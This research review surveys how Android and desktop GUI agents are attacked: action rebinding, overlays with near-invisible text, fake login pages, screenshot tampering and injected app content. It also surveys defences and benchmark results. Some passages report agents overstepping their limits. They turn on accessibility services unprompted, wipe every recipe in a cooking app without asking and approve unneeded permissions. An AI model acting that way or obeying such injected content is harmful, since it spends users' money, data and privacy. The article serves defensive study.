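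A simpler precaution for anyone running an agent on a spare phone is to turn off animations in the accessibility settings, as TU Wien Informatics recommends for worried users. Animations help people notice that the screen has changed, but an agent that sees only still pictures loses almost nothing without them, and it is less likely to take a screenshot of a half-finished transition.

Even if Google's rule worked perfectly, it would ensure only that the target is visible when the tap lands. That target may still differ from what the agent saw in its screenshot.

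Agents on other platforms have the same problem. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes it in agents that control a whole computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Ordinary software can often avoid it by locking a file while checking and using it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that browser agents have no equivalent, because they can't check a web page and act on it in a single step.

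## An app that changes the screen while the agent is thinking

Google's fix for TapTrap stops a tap from reaching a screen that the user can barely see. But an agent can also tap the wrong screen when it is fully visible, if an app brings that screen to the front while the agent is deciding what to do. Qian and colleagues call this action rebinding, and ACM CCS, a leading computer security conference, accepted their study of it for 2026.

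In the main example, a user asks an agent to write a note in a notes app. The agent opens the app, takes a screenshot and correctly decides to tap the button for a new note. But the notes app is malicious and opens a shopping app while the model is working, so the agent's tap lands on the purchase button. This is the same mistake as answering a phone call instead of sending a message, except that an app caused it on purpose.

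### Six agents and fifteen tasks

Qian and colleagues tested six popular open-source agents, mostly on one phone running Android 15. Their malicious app was a modified version of an ordinary open-source app and had none of the permissions that Android classes as dangerous. They tried to make the agents carry out 15 unwanted tasks in other apps, such as taking a photo, sending a text message, deleting files and buying something. Eight of the tasks needed only one redirected tap.

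| Agent | Average gap between screenshot and tap (seconds) | Unwanted tasks carried out, of 15 | Unrelated prompts approved, of 10 | Expected-looking prompts approved, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v3 | 10.96–15.43 | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Droidrun | 10.95–11.98 | 15 | 0 | 8 |
| mobile-use | 9.90–11.19 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| AppAgent | not reported | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| MobiAgent | 5.50–5.58 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
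| AutoGLM | 4.18–5.18 | 13 | 0 | 10 |

The gaps are averages over ten runs of each of three tasks, so individual gaps may have been shorter or longer. In two of the unsuccessful cases, one each for mobile-use and MobiAgent, the agent couldn't make the purchase at all.

Seven tasks, including installing an app, turning on a VPN and giving an app access to the user's photos, needed a single tap and no confirmation. The attack worked on all seven in all six agents. All eight failures came in tasks that needed several steps or a confirmation, and five of them were with AppAgent. The results show whether the attack worked on each task, but not how often it would work over repeated attempts. Still, the 42 successes on the simplest tasks leave little doubt that the weakness is general.

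Four of the six agents read the element tree, but this didn't protect them. Droidrun and AppAgent, for instance, use the tree to find a button, then tap the point at its centre.

The researchers used the same model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, in every agent that let them choose, so the six agents don't represent six different models. This matters mainly for the confirmation prompts, where the model had to judge what it saw. With the redirected taps, the model's decision was right and the error came afterwards.

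### Why the older defences don't react

The touch block checks for other apps' windows above the target, and here there are none. The target is also fully opaque, so the rule that Google added after TapTrap doesn't stop the tap. The limits on opening screens from the background don't apply either, because the malicious app is in the foreground when it opens the target.

Permissions don't help because the malicious app never performs the restricted action itself. When the agent's tap sends a text message, Android checks whether the messaging app has permission to send messages, which it does. The tap comes from an agent that the user has trusted to operate the phone. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of a program that has none.

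Many defences designed for AI agents have a similar difficulty because they target prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text on a screen or web page to give the agent new instructions. They check for suspicious text or for reasoning that departs from the user's request. In the notes example, the screen contained an ordinary button and the agent had a good reason to press it, so these defences had nothing to detect.

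The researchers' app also evaded all 67 malware scanners on VirusTotal and all 48 on VirSCAN. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because scanners rely heavily on recognising known malware, and this app was new. The tests also didn't include Google Play's review. Still, a scanner that examines an app's code would have trouble telling this one from a legitimate app that opens another app.

### What agents do at a confirmation prompt

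Apps often ask for confirmation before doing something serious, which gives an agent a chance to notice that it is in the wrong place. Qian and colleagues tested this with a prompt asking whether to delete the selected files. Six agents each reached the prompt ten times after an unrelated screen and ten times after one that made the deletion seem like part of the task. They approved 1 of 60 prompts after the unrelated screen and 34 of 60 after the other.

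Across all six agents, approvals rose from 2% to 57%. Only AutoGLM's results match the increase from 0% to 100% described in the paper's introduction, and Mobile-Agent-v3 and AppAgent still refused seven times out of ten. With ten attempts per agent, small differences between agents mean little. But a safeguard that fails more than half the time is a poor one for something as serious as deleting files.

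The refusals show that the models could understand the prompt and reject it. But they judged it by whether it fitted the task they thought they were doing, and the malicious app had influenced their idea of that task. A user who asked the agent to write a note knows that this doesn't require deleting files, whatever the last screen showed.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study with no attacker, found a similar pattern. The researchers showed imitation Android permission prompts to four models while they worked on 67 tasks in five apps. Some permissions were necessary, such as letting a clock app send notifications so that an alarm could go off, while others were unnecessary, such as giving the same app the microphone so that the user could stop the alarm by voice. Three independent experts checked the researchers' judgements about which permissions were necessary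 and largely agreed.

The models approved many permissions that the task didn't need, from 25.6% for GPT-5 to 69.2% for a Gemini 3 Flash model. In another test, a calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes no sense for a calendar. The models approved the request 6 times out of 41 during a music task, but 43 times out of 56 during a calendar task. The prompt was identical, so the difference came from the agent's task.

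Extra instructions had mixed results. When the researchers told the models to ask themselves whether the task required a permission, Gemini's unnecessary approvals fell from 69.2% to 22.7%, and it still approved 94% of the necessary permissions. GPT-5's unnecessary approvals fell to 2.6%, but its approvals of necessary permissions also fell, from 67.6% to 34.9%. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated unnecessary approvals in all four models, but the best of them approved only 52.9% of necessary permissions, and GPT-5 only 16.2%.

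Because an agent that refuses everything is safe but can't do much, *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* suggests separating permission approval from the task itself, though it doesn't test such a system. The paper used artificial prompts and only one agent framework, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. But together with the results for file deletion, they make it hard to recommend letting an agent approve its own permission prompts.

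Making a permission tedious to grant doesn't seem to help either. Qian and colleagues found that once the accessibility settings were on the screen, agents often went through the remaining steps and turned the service on without being told to, reasoning that the app needed it to work properly. A malicious app could therefore gain lasting control of the phone from an agent that was trying to help.

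### Why a list of permitted apps didn't help

Qian and colleagues found that limiting an agent to a list of the apps it needs for a task made their attack easier, even though the limit seems sensible. Such a list controls which apps the agent may choose to open, and the agent in the notes example never chose to open the shopping app. The malicious notes app has to be on the list because the user asked the agent to use it.

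The agent discovers that it is in a forbidden app only when it takes its next screenshot, after the tap has landed. It then treats the forbidden app as an error and takes the quickest route back to the permitted one, which is the malicious app. The researchers describe this behaviour but don't give success rates with and without a list, so it isn't clear how much difference the list made. If the phone enforced the list when each tap arrived, it could stop the tap from reaching the shopping app.

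Agents also return to the original app without a list, because their developers want them to recover from pop-ups and network faults instead of giving up. During an attack, each return gives the malicious app another chance to redirect a tap. Three of the five agents tested for this returned every time, and the other two did so in 45.7% of attempts.

In one case, an agent meant to open another app but noticed that Google Photos was on the screen. It concluded, "This indicates the previous launch step was not successful," and went back to the Home screen to try again. It took the wrong app for a harmless fault and didn't consider that its last tap might have done something in Google Photos.

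An agent would be safer if it stopped when an unexpected app appeared, found out what its last tap did, and told the user. This would also interrupt tasks for harmless events such as incoming calls, which would annoy some users. A compromise would be to continue after a harmless interruption but stop if the last tap could have sent, bought or deleted something. No one seems to have tested either rule against this attack.

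Qian and colleagues point out that safety measures which make an agent reason for longer before it acts also lengthen the gap between the screenshot and the action. Reasoning about the same screenshot again may catch a bad decision, but it can't detect that the screen has since changed.

### What an attacker would need

The attack is less of a threat than you would expect from its success rates, because it requires the user to have installed a malicious app and then given the agent a task that involves it. An agent that only uses a bank's app and a well-known messaging app would be much harder to attack this way.

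The attacker also has to know where the target button will be. Qian and colleagues argue that this is realistic because apps look much the same on most phones. But people use different text sizes, phone makers alter Android's own screens, and apps change with each update. Even in the researchers' tests, the phone's screen layout made the file-deletion task fail with two of the agents.

For the multi-step tasks, the researchers chose target apps that they knew would keep their place when the user left and came back. The results therefore show that multi-step attacks are possible on such apps, but not how common such apps are. Banking apps that log users out when they switch to another app would probably be harder to attack this way.

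The attack also depends on nobody watching the screen, but people use agents partly so they don't have to watch. By the time they look, it may be impossible to undo a purchase or a sent message.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Qian and colleagues tested only open-source agents, not the assistants that phone makers build in, which many more people are likely to use. Those assistants could check which app is in front before every tap, but we don't know whether they do. The researchers did not test a remedy or report any replies from the agents' developers, and none of the six projects seems to have responded publicly.

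### Would faster agents solve the problem?

Most of the gap between reading the screen and acting is the model's computing time, so a faster model would shorten it. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 350 everyday tasks in 94 commercial apps and found that proprietary models were generally slower than open ones but completed more tasks. The most capable agents may therefore also have the longest gap.

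In tests with no attacker, Sui and colleagues name actions that no longer match the screen, because the model took too long, as one of three main causes of failure. This delay makes agents worse at ordinary tasks, so developers have a good reason to deal with it even if they think action rebinding is unlikely.

Running the model on the phone avoids sending screenshots to a server, but a phone's processor is much slower than a server's. *PastForward* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 8.34 seconds of model time per step on a Samsung Galaxy S26 Ultra, even with a small model. *MobileExplorer* (2026) reports tens of seconds per step for on-device agents.

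Several recent systems reduce these times. *MobiInfer* (2026) cut a one-step task on a device from 11.47 seconds to 6.83. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (2026) reports reductions of up to 85.0% per step by making better use of the AI processors in phones. But 6.83 seconds is still longer than AutoGLM's gap, which was long enough for the attack to work.

An agent can also do some of its thinking before the screen appears. Park and colleagues built a system that predicts the next screen from earlier tasks and starts working on it while the phone is still responding to the last tap. The system keeps that work only if the real screen matches the prediction. This shortens the gap between seeing the screen and acting, because less thinking remains. But only 11% to 16% of steps repeated an earlier one exactly, so most steps would benefit less. Combined with their other improvements,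 the system made steps on phones and similar devices 1.63 to 2.36 times as fast.

*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) takes the idea further by preparing responses to possible events in advance. The agent can then react quickly, but only to events someone has foreseen, so the method is more useful for a pop-up that appears every day than for a change an attacker has planned.

Much larger reductions are possible if the model doesn't write out its answer. *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores every available button and picks the highest-scoring one. It took 51.5 to 74 milliseconds per decision on a server processor, while a conventional model took 207 milliseconds on the same machine. Even 207 milliseconds is far below the gaps in current Android agents, whose models are often larger, write out their reasoning and may run on a distant server.

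Speed like this could make some protections designed for people work for agents too. If an agent's whole gap were shorter than half a second, a browser's half-second delay would block its click on any permission prompt that appeared after the screenshot, just as it blocks the second click of a double-click. But the times for GUI-JEPA leave out capturing the screen and reading the element tree. The system was also less accurate when given only the user's overall goal, choosing the right action in 61.0% of steps, compared with 70.9% for the conventional model. Wang and colleagues tested single steps from recorded tasks, so it isn't known how well the system would complete a whole task on a real phone.

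A short gap doesn't guarantee a correct click either, since people also press the wrong thing when a screen changes at the last moment. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) separated the effect of the agent's speed from the effect of outdated information. Agents had to click on a balloon that moved across the screen while the model was thinking. At the higher balloon speeds, clicks aimed at the original position always missed. When the system updated the position just before clicking, every click hit, although the agent took exactly as long to respond.

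Rerunning the model on a new screenshot was often worse than keeping the original action. When the target was a slowly moving balloon, the original click always hit it, but an agent that reran its model always missed because the balloon had moved again. Rerunning the model worked well only when the screen changed once and then stayed still. For example, when a login code changed during the task, agents that reran the model entered the right code in 98 of 100 attempts, and agents that kept their original answer never did.

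Chen and Wang's quick update works when the right action stays the same and only its position or text has changed. It failed in a trading task where the signal reversed and the agent should have chosen a different action. Action rebinding is closer to the trading task, because the button for a new note is no longer on the screen and the agent should not tap at all. An agent that looked for the most similar button in the shopping app could still make the purchase.

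## Text people cannot see and screens that are fake

In action rebinding, the agent reads its screenshot correctly and the screen changes afterwards. Other attacks change what the agent reads, so its decision is wrong from the start. An app can add text that people can't see, imitate another app's login page, or alter the screenshot before it reaches the model. An attacker with no app on the phone can try to mislead the agent with an ordinary review or message.

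### Reading faint text

A screenshot records the exact colour of every pixel, including differences too small for people to notice. Zhang and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could read text on a nearly transparent overlay. They used five levels of faintness, from text that people can't normally see to text they might spot by looking closely. They tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 20 trials each at every level.

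Every model read the text in at least 18 of the 20 trials at each level, for a total of 596 successes in 600 trials. The four failures came from two models, at the two faintest levels. Zhang and colleagues took the limits of human eyesight from earlier research, so their results are stronger evidence that models can read the text than that people can't.

The screenshot also includes parts of the picture that the phone never displays. Most phones have rounded corners and a notch or hole for the camera, but the screenshot is a full rectangle. All five agents in the study could read text in the hidden areas.

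These results don't show that a model will follow instructions in the hidden text. The overlay in the main test contained a harmless sentence, "This is a line of text", and a trial counted as a success if the model could read it. The researchers deliberately did not study how to word an instruction so that a model obeys it. In tests with visible text and dialogs, the share of successful attacks has ranged from under 3% to over 90%, depending on the model, the task and the wording. Faint text helps an attacker hide the message from a person watching the phone, who might notice a strange message in plain sight.

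### Why Android's touch block lets it through

Android's touch block lets touches pass through faint overlays so that screen filters keep working. This makes sense for a person, who can see the app through the tint. But the block is based on how much of the app an overlay hides, while the danger for an agent comes from what the overlay adds to the screen, such as text too faint for people to see.

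A screenshot doesn't show which app drew each part of the screen, so the model takes a faint sentence on an overlay as part of the app underneath. Making an overlay fainter reduces the risk to a person but does little to reduce it for a model that can read almost invisible text.

Suppose an agent is comparing sellers in a shopping app, and another app's faint overlay recommends one of them. If the agent believes the recommendation, it taps that seller's real button. Android delivers the tap to that button because the overlay hides almost nothing. A stricter opacity limit wouldn't solve the problem, because Android checks opacity only at the point of the tap, and the text may be elsewhere on the screen.

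Hiding overlays altogether works better, but only in apps whose developers have turned that protection on. ClickShield's image comparison should in principle also reveal added text, but an agent would need it for every screenshot, not just for taps on sensitive buttons, and nobody seems to have tried this.

### A false login screen

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents would enter a password on a fake page. Their test app waited for the messaging app WeChat to open and immediately covered it with an imitation of WeChat's login screen. They told each of the five agents to log in to WeChat. All five tried to enter the credentials on the fake page in all 20 trials.

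The attack succeeded in all hundred trials, but they covered only three models, because three of the agents used GPT-4o. The instruction also led the agents to expect a login page. A harder test would have shown the fake page during a task that didn't require logging in. People often miss fake login pages too, as they did in the test of Bianchi's security sign. The result therefore shows that these agents didn't check whose page they were on, but not that they are easier to fool than people.

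The test app needed accessibility access, which Google has made harder to get. Checking which app was in the foreground could also have exposed the fake, however closely it resembled the real page.

The attack works because the agent has the password. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and includes the password in the request, so the agent is ready to type it into any login page that appears. Leaving the password out of the request would protect it, unless the user then takes over and types it into the same fake page.

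Text an agent types may leak to other apps even on the real login page. Three of the five agents sent typed text through an Android message that any app could receive without special permission. Open-AutoGLM sent everything it typed this way, while MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 sent only the characters that the usual method couldn't handle. In the researchers' tests with such characters, another app captured the text every time. Developers can fix this by addressing the message to one particular app.

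### Changing the screenshot on its way to the model

Four of the five agents saved each screenshot in storage shared with other apps, and the computer running the agent collected it a fraction of a second later. In between, an app with permission to change files there could alter the screenshot. This is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, with a much shorter gap than the one between screenshot and tap.

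The attack succeeded in at least 19 of 20 trials with each of the four agents. As with the faint text, success meant that the model recognised what the researchers had added, not that it obeyed an instruction. The phone's display looks normal to the user throughout. Checking the saved screenshots later might not help, because the researchers could also make changes that models detected and people didn't.

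The fifth agent, MobA, resisted the attack because it sends the screenshot straight to the computer without creating a file on the phone that another app could alter. This defence has the clearest evidence of any in this area. It doesn't rely on the model's judgement, and other developers could adopt it without changing how their agents reason. Zhang and colleagues also suggest taking several screenshots in quick succession and comparing them, but that could raise false alarms when a video or animation is playing.

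Sending screenshots directly to the agent ensures only that it gets an accurate picture of the display, including any fake login page or faint overlay.

### Deception in plain sight

Much more research covers deception that a person could see. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 110 cases using simulated Android phones with 14 apps. In 75 of them, a misleading overlay or a fake text-message notification appeared while the agent was working. The others tested whether agents would carry out harmful requests from the user or mishandle sensitive information already on the phone.

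The researchers counted how often an agent went along with an attack, fully or partly, and left out cases where it failed for unrelated reasons. By this measure, GPT-5 was vulnerable in 16.4% of cases, while the other models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were vulnerable in 40% to about 56%. These figures cover all the test cases, not just overlays, although overlays and notifications were the most effective type of attack. GPT-5 also completed more tasks than any other model, so its lower rate didn't come from doing less.

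*Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentHazard, a system for testing attacks by people who have no app on the phone. It changes text where outsiders can normally write, such as product descriptions and social media posts. The researchers tested seven agents on 58 tasks in eight apps. Messages written by people misled the agents in 28.8% of cases on average, compared with 9.8% for bare commands such as "Click here!". Messages meant to make the agent give up or stop early worked best, at 43.1%.

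### Results for newer models

Those scores come from models that companies have since replaced. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reused the older attacks on newer agents, then tried messages adapted to each agent and task. Its fake dialogs appeared inside altered copies of ordinary apps, which people might install to avoid advertisements, for example.

| Agent | Text from AgentHazard | Adapted text | Dialogs from GhostEI-Bench | Adapted dialogs |
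|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.6% | 81.8% | 2.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model to locate buttons | 10.6% | 78.0% | 5.1% | 95.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model that can run on a phone | 40.9% | 78.8% | 27.4% | 92.3% |

The ready-made attacks were written for other apps, so they often didn't fit the task, and agents ignored them. Gemini 3.1 Pro would look almost safe if tested only on these attacks, but the low scores are weak evidence of how well it resists a message that does fit.

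The results for the adapted attacks probably overstate the everyday risk. Jin and colleagues could watch each agent do the task beforehand and had up to 15 attempts to mislead it, and few attackers would know that much about a stranger's agent. They also counted a dialog as successful as soon as the agent pressed the accept button. Still, the attacks were hard to notice from the outcome of the task. In tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro could normally complete, it finished the user's task after 68.1% of the successful attacks that weren't designed to disrupt the task.

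Two other 2026 studies found lower rates, but still far too high for an agent with access to someone's messages and money. In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put malicious instructions into emails, posts, web pages and files for 142 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro at least partly followed the instructions in 66.9% of the cases where it encountered them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 47.5%. MAI-UI-8B, a small specialised model, had the lowest rate, 40.4%, but it never reached the malicious content in 53 of the tasks, so its rate is based on fewer cases. The researchers suspect that this rate partly reflects a lack of skill.

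*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,111 altered screenshots from popular apps and found attack success rates of 23.0% to 30.2%. It recorded only the agent's next action, so a wrong tap counted as a success even if the agent might have corrected it later. Within one family of models, the rate fell only slightly with size, from 28.9% for the smallest to 23.0% for the largest. The action the attacker wanted made a much bigger difference. Some requests to wait or follow a link succeeded up to 88% of the time, presumably because they sounded like normal instructions from an app.

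The rates aren't directly comparable, since each study chose its own tasks and definition of success. We also learn little about overlays from them. Jin and colleagues left overlays out because they need a special permission, and *MobileWorldSafety* covers only content inside apps. GhostEI-Bench is still the main test of whether agents follow instructions shown in an overlay, and it has no results for the newest models.

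### Cleaning up the picture

Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the contrast of each screenshot before the model reads it. Faint text would either disappear, which is useful, or become obvious, which helps only if the system then detects that it doesn't belong there. The models in their study could already read the text, so higher contrast could just make it more prominent. A strong adjustment could also remove pale grey text that the agent needs, such as a delivery charge in small print.

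The researchers describe contrast processing as partial protection but report no test of it. The nearest evidence comes from *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents choosing between products, hotels and similar options, in which image processing sometimes made attacks more successful. Most of those attacks used altered titles and pictures rather than faint overlays, so the result may not apply to overlays, but it is a reason to test contrast processing before relying on it.

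Masking the parts of the screenshot that the display hides is a safer choice. Android already gives apps the shape of the corners and the camera cutout, and developers have no good reason to put anything important there. Zhang and colleagues call masking a workaround and would prefer phones on which the screenshot and the visible display match. Masking takes little effort, but it doesn't protect the rest of the screen.

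Ordinary code could also compare the screenshot with the element tree, which is the app's own description of its screen, and warn the agent about any mismatch. Text that appears only in the screenshot might come from an overlay or from tampering with the screenshot. This check would raise false alarms, because apps often put words inside images and some provide a poor element tree.

Comparing the screenshot with the element tree can't detect a fake login page, because the page has its own element tree that matches what it shows. It also can't detect a malicious review, which is a real part of the app and should appear in both the screenshot and the tree. AgentHazard simulates this case by altering both together.

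Giving the model both the element tree and the screenshot is not itself a check. In AgentHazard's single-step tests, misleading content fooled GPT-4o 29.2% of the time when it had only the element tree, 42.3% with only the screenshot, and 44.2% with both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was fooled less often but showed the same pattern, rising from 16.3% to 23.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models found the false content more convincing because it appeared in both sources.

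### Making the model more suspicious

If misleading content can't be removed from the picture, training might make the model less likely to follow it. Liu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples that paired misleading content with the correct action. It then followed misleading content 33.0% of the time, compared with 46.4% for a copy trained on the same tasks without the misleading content.

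But the original model, before either kind of training, had followed it only 27.9% of the time. It was also much worse at ordinary tasks, choosing correctly in 32.3% of them, compared with about 50% after training. Training the model to operate apps seems to have made it more susceptible to the attack, and the defensive training undid only part of that. This was one small model trained on several hundred tasks, and a larger effort might do better.

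A simpler option is to warn the model in its instructions that screen content may be untrustworthy. In *MobileWorldSafety*, this cut the attack success rate from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the improvement came from agents that resisted the attack but then failed to finish the user's task. With the warning, the number of tasks in which Qwen3.5 did this rose from 2 to 20, while the number it completed safely rose only from 58 to 60. An unfinished task is usually better than a stolen password, but users may not tolerate unfinished tasks for long.

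Having the model review its own actions also helped modestly in GhostEI-Bench, where GPT-4o's vulnerability rate fell from 54.9% to 48.8%. More reasoning didn't help the two models tested with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's vulnerability rate stayed at 40.0% and it completed fewer tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose from 55.1% to 60.0%.

Using a separate model to inspect each screenshot produces false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini flagged 98.3% of crude pop-up windows but only 37.9% of screens with altered text. It also flagged 10.3% of clean screens. A different model flagged 58.7% of the altered *MIRAGE* screenshots and 36.5% of the clean ones.

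Even the lower false alarm rate is too high for everyday use. Jin and colleagues adapted their test tasks from a collection in which the average task takes about 28 steps. If a detector wrongly flagged 10.3% of clean screens, independently at each step, it would interrupt about 95% of 28-step tasks at least once, and users would soon learn to dismiss the warnings.

Looking for screens that seem fake is probably the wrong approach. Guo and colleagues found no connection between how realistic an altered screen looked and whether the attack worked. In tests by Hu and colleagues, far more detectors missed subtle changes than conspicuous ones.

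### Why the agent may not ask first

An agent can be required to ask the user before doing anything serious. In many designs this safeguard can fail, because the model judges which actions are serious from the same screen the attacker has manipulated.

Zhang and colleagues argue that false screens, hidden text and altered screenshots can all make a dangerous action look routine to an agent. For example, suppose a user tells an agent to ask before buying anything, but a false message in a shopping app says that the purchase button shows delivery times. The agent would treat pressing the button as a lookup, so it wouldn't ask.

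In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent to delete one recipe from a cooking app. A false message said that the task was impossible, and the agent concluded that the app was broken. To repair it, the agent opened the phone's settings and cleared all the app's data without asking the user, which deleted every recipe. A rule about asking before deleting anything would have worked only if the agent had recognised its repair as a deletion.

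Even when a deceived agent asks the user for permission, its question may be misleading. If the model writes the question itself, it might ask to check delivery times, and the user would have no reason to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that the need for user confirmation depend on what the action does, not on how the model reads the screen. This is fairly easy for passwords. The program that runs the agent knows which password the user provided, so it can stop and ask for approval whenever the model tries to type it, whatever page is showing. The request should name the app that will receive the password, and that name should come from Android, because a fake page that fooled the agent may also fool the user.

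Taps are harder to judge because the program may have only a pair of coordinates, which look the same for a purchase as for a search. It needs a reliable way to find out what is at that point, and the model's description of the button is not reliable.

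## Checking the screen again before the action is sent

The most direct defence against the screen changing between the agent's screenshot and its tap is to check the screen again just before tapping, and to stop if something relevant has changed. Ordinary code has to do this check, because a model would take several more seconds, during which the screen could change again. The code only compares the new screen with the old one, so it can't detect a false screen that was already there when the agent took its first screenshot.

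### Comparing two screenshots

In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Wenpeng Xu tested this defence on an Ubuntu Linux desktop. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the agent's gap averaged 6.51 seconds over 10 tasks and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, similar to the gaps of Android agents. Xu wrote a short program that takes a new screenshot before each click and makes three comparisons. If any comparison shows a suspicious difference, the program cancels the click.

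The first comparison covers a 160-by-160-pixel square around the point the agent is about to click. The program converts the old and new versions to greyscale and calculates their structural similarity, a standard score for how closely the patterns in two pictures match. Identical pictures score 1, and the program cancels the click if the score is below 0.92. Harmless activity, such as pointer movements and ordinary animations, never brought the score below 0.97. This comparison can detect a new window over the target, but not changes outside the square.

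The second comparison covers the rest of the screen. The program counts the pixels whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, and cancels the click if they make up more than 0.2% of the area. On the screen Xu used, that is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. The comparison can therefore detect a small notification in a corner, but not whether the notification matters.

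The third compares the lists of open windows at the two times. It cancels the click if a new window's title contains one of five words, such as "alert" or "warning". This can reveal a new window that changes very few pixels, but it can't reveal a window that was already open and hidden when the agent took its first screenshot, because that window is on both lists.

### What the check stopped

Xu ran a malicious program on the same desktop as the agent. The program changed the screen one second after the agent took a screenshot, and Xu ran 45 trials for each type of change.

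| What changed after the screenshot | Misdirected clicks without the check | Clicks cancelled with the check | Comparison that detected the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banner appeared in the corner | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Whole screen |
| A warning appeared in the centre | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Whole screen |
| A window covered the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Target area (30), whole screen (15) |
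| A window covered the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Target area |
| A web page changed invisibly | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 | Whole screen, by chance |

The check cancelled the click in all 180 trials in which a window appeared, and it added less than 0.1 seconds to each action. The first two comparisons alone stopped all 180 clicks, so the list of windows made no difference.

Half of those 180 trials used a banner or a warning, neither of which had misdirected any clicks when the check was off. The banner was far from the target, so the click would have landed where the agent intended. Cancelling it was arguably a mistake, and an ordinary notification of the same size would also cause the check to cancel the click. The other 90 trials are better evidence for the check, because the unprotected agent misdirected 75 clicks in them and the protected agent misdirected none.

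The trials also covered only 12 combinations of task and window, each repeated 15 times. They show that the check works consistently in those situations but provide little evidence about others. Xu describes the limit of 0.92 as leaving a margin of at least 0.28 from the attacks, but windows that covered the button scored as high as 0.89, only 0.03 below the limit. Lowering the limit even slightly to reduce false alarms could therefore cause the check to miss attacks.

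Xu repeated the tests with GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus, and the check missed only one window. Qwen had taken 35.2 seconds to decide, and the window had closed by itself after 30, so there was nothing left to detect. (Xu gives the success rate for that set as 99.3%, but 44 out of 45 is 97.8%.)

The check failed almost completely when the web page changed without any visible difference. In these trials, the agent clicked "Place Order" on a checkout page and the browser sent the form to the attacker's address. The program cancelled only one click, because of an unrelated animation. No comparison of screenshots could detect the change, because the two pictures were the same. Xu suggests a fourth comparison that would examine the page's structure, but did not build it.

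A malicious program on a desktop can often do the damage without tricking an agent, because it runs with the user's rights. Android keeps apps apart much more strictly, so this kind of defence could be more useful on a phone. No one seems to have published a test of Xu's method on Android.

### How often it would stop for no reason

Xu found no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but 30 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the program wrongly cancelled 9.5% of harmless clicks, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.905³⁰) of seeing no false alarms in 30 trials. The true rate could therefore be nearly 10%, which would interrupt almost every long task. It would take about 300 trials without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

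The tests with the invisible web page allow a better estimate of the false alarm rate. The attack changed nothing that the program could detect, so any click the program cancelled was in effect a false alarm. This happened once in 45 trials with each of the three models. Adding the 30 harmless trials gives 3 false alarms in 165 trials, or about 1.8%. If false alarms occur independently, even this lower rate would interrupt about 40% of 28-step tasks.

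Harmless changes would probably cancel more clicks on real desktops. Xu set the limits on a clean installation of Ubuntu, where a blinking cursor, the clock and similar activity changed less than 0.05% of the pixels each second. Most people also have chat messages, email notifications and web pages with moving advertisements. An advertisement can cancel a click by changing an area only 64 pixels square. Xu estimates that setting new limits for another desktop would take about 30 harmless trials and less than an hour. But no limit can distinguish a harmless notification from a harmful window if both change the same number of pixels.

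On a phone, one app usually fills the screen, so a switch to another app would change most of the picture and be easy to detect. But videos and advertisements also take up more of a small screen, so false alarms could be more common.

Ignoring everything far from the target would reduce false alarms, but an agent's decision can depend on something elsewhere on the screen, such as the total price. Xu's program could miss that kind of change anyway. Raising a fare from $500 to $700 changes only one digit, which usually affects far fewer than 4,100 pixels.

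### Watching the page instead of the picture

A browser has more precise information about what has changed. It keeps a structured description of each web page, similar to Android's element tree, and can notify a program whenever that description changes. *Atomicity for Agents*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, describes a defence that uses these notifications. While the model is processing, a monitor records any element that appears, disappears or changes size, as well as changes to text and to properties such as a link's address. It is meant to ignore cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour. If the monitor has recorded any change by the time the agent is ready to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

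The researchers tested the monitor on nine pages they had built and five real websites, with 10 runs of each case. In one case, the agent could buy a plane ticket for up to $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was processing the page. Page changes caused mistakes in all 14 cases without the monitor and in none with it. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. Telling the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because the page changes after the model has processed it.

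These results measure how many mistakes the monitor prevented, but not how many tasks the agent completed. On Yahoo Finance, one of the real websites, the agent had to report the current price of Apple shares, which changes every few seconds while the market is open. A monitor that stops the agent after any text change might never let it finish. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary interruptions, but they don't report how often this happened. They suggest that websites keep their buttons still and separate advertisements from the main controls. These changes would also help human users, but sites that earn money from accidental clicks have little reason to make them.

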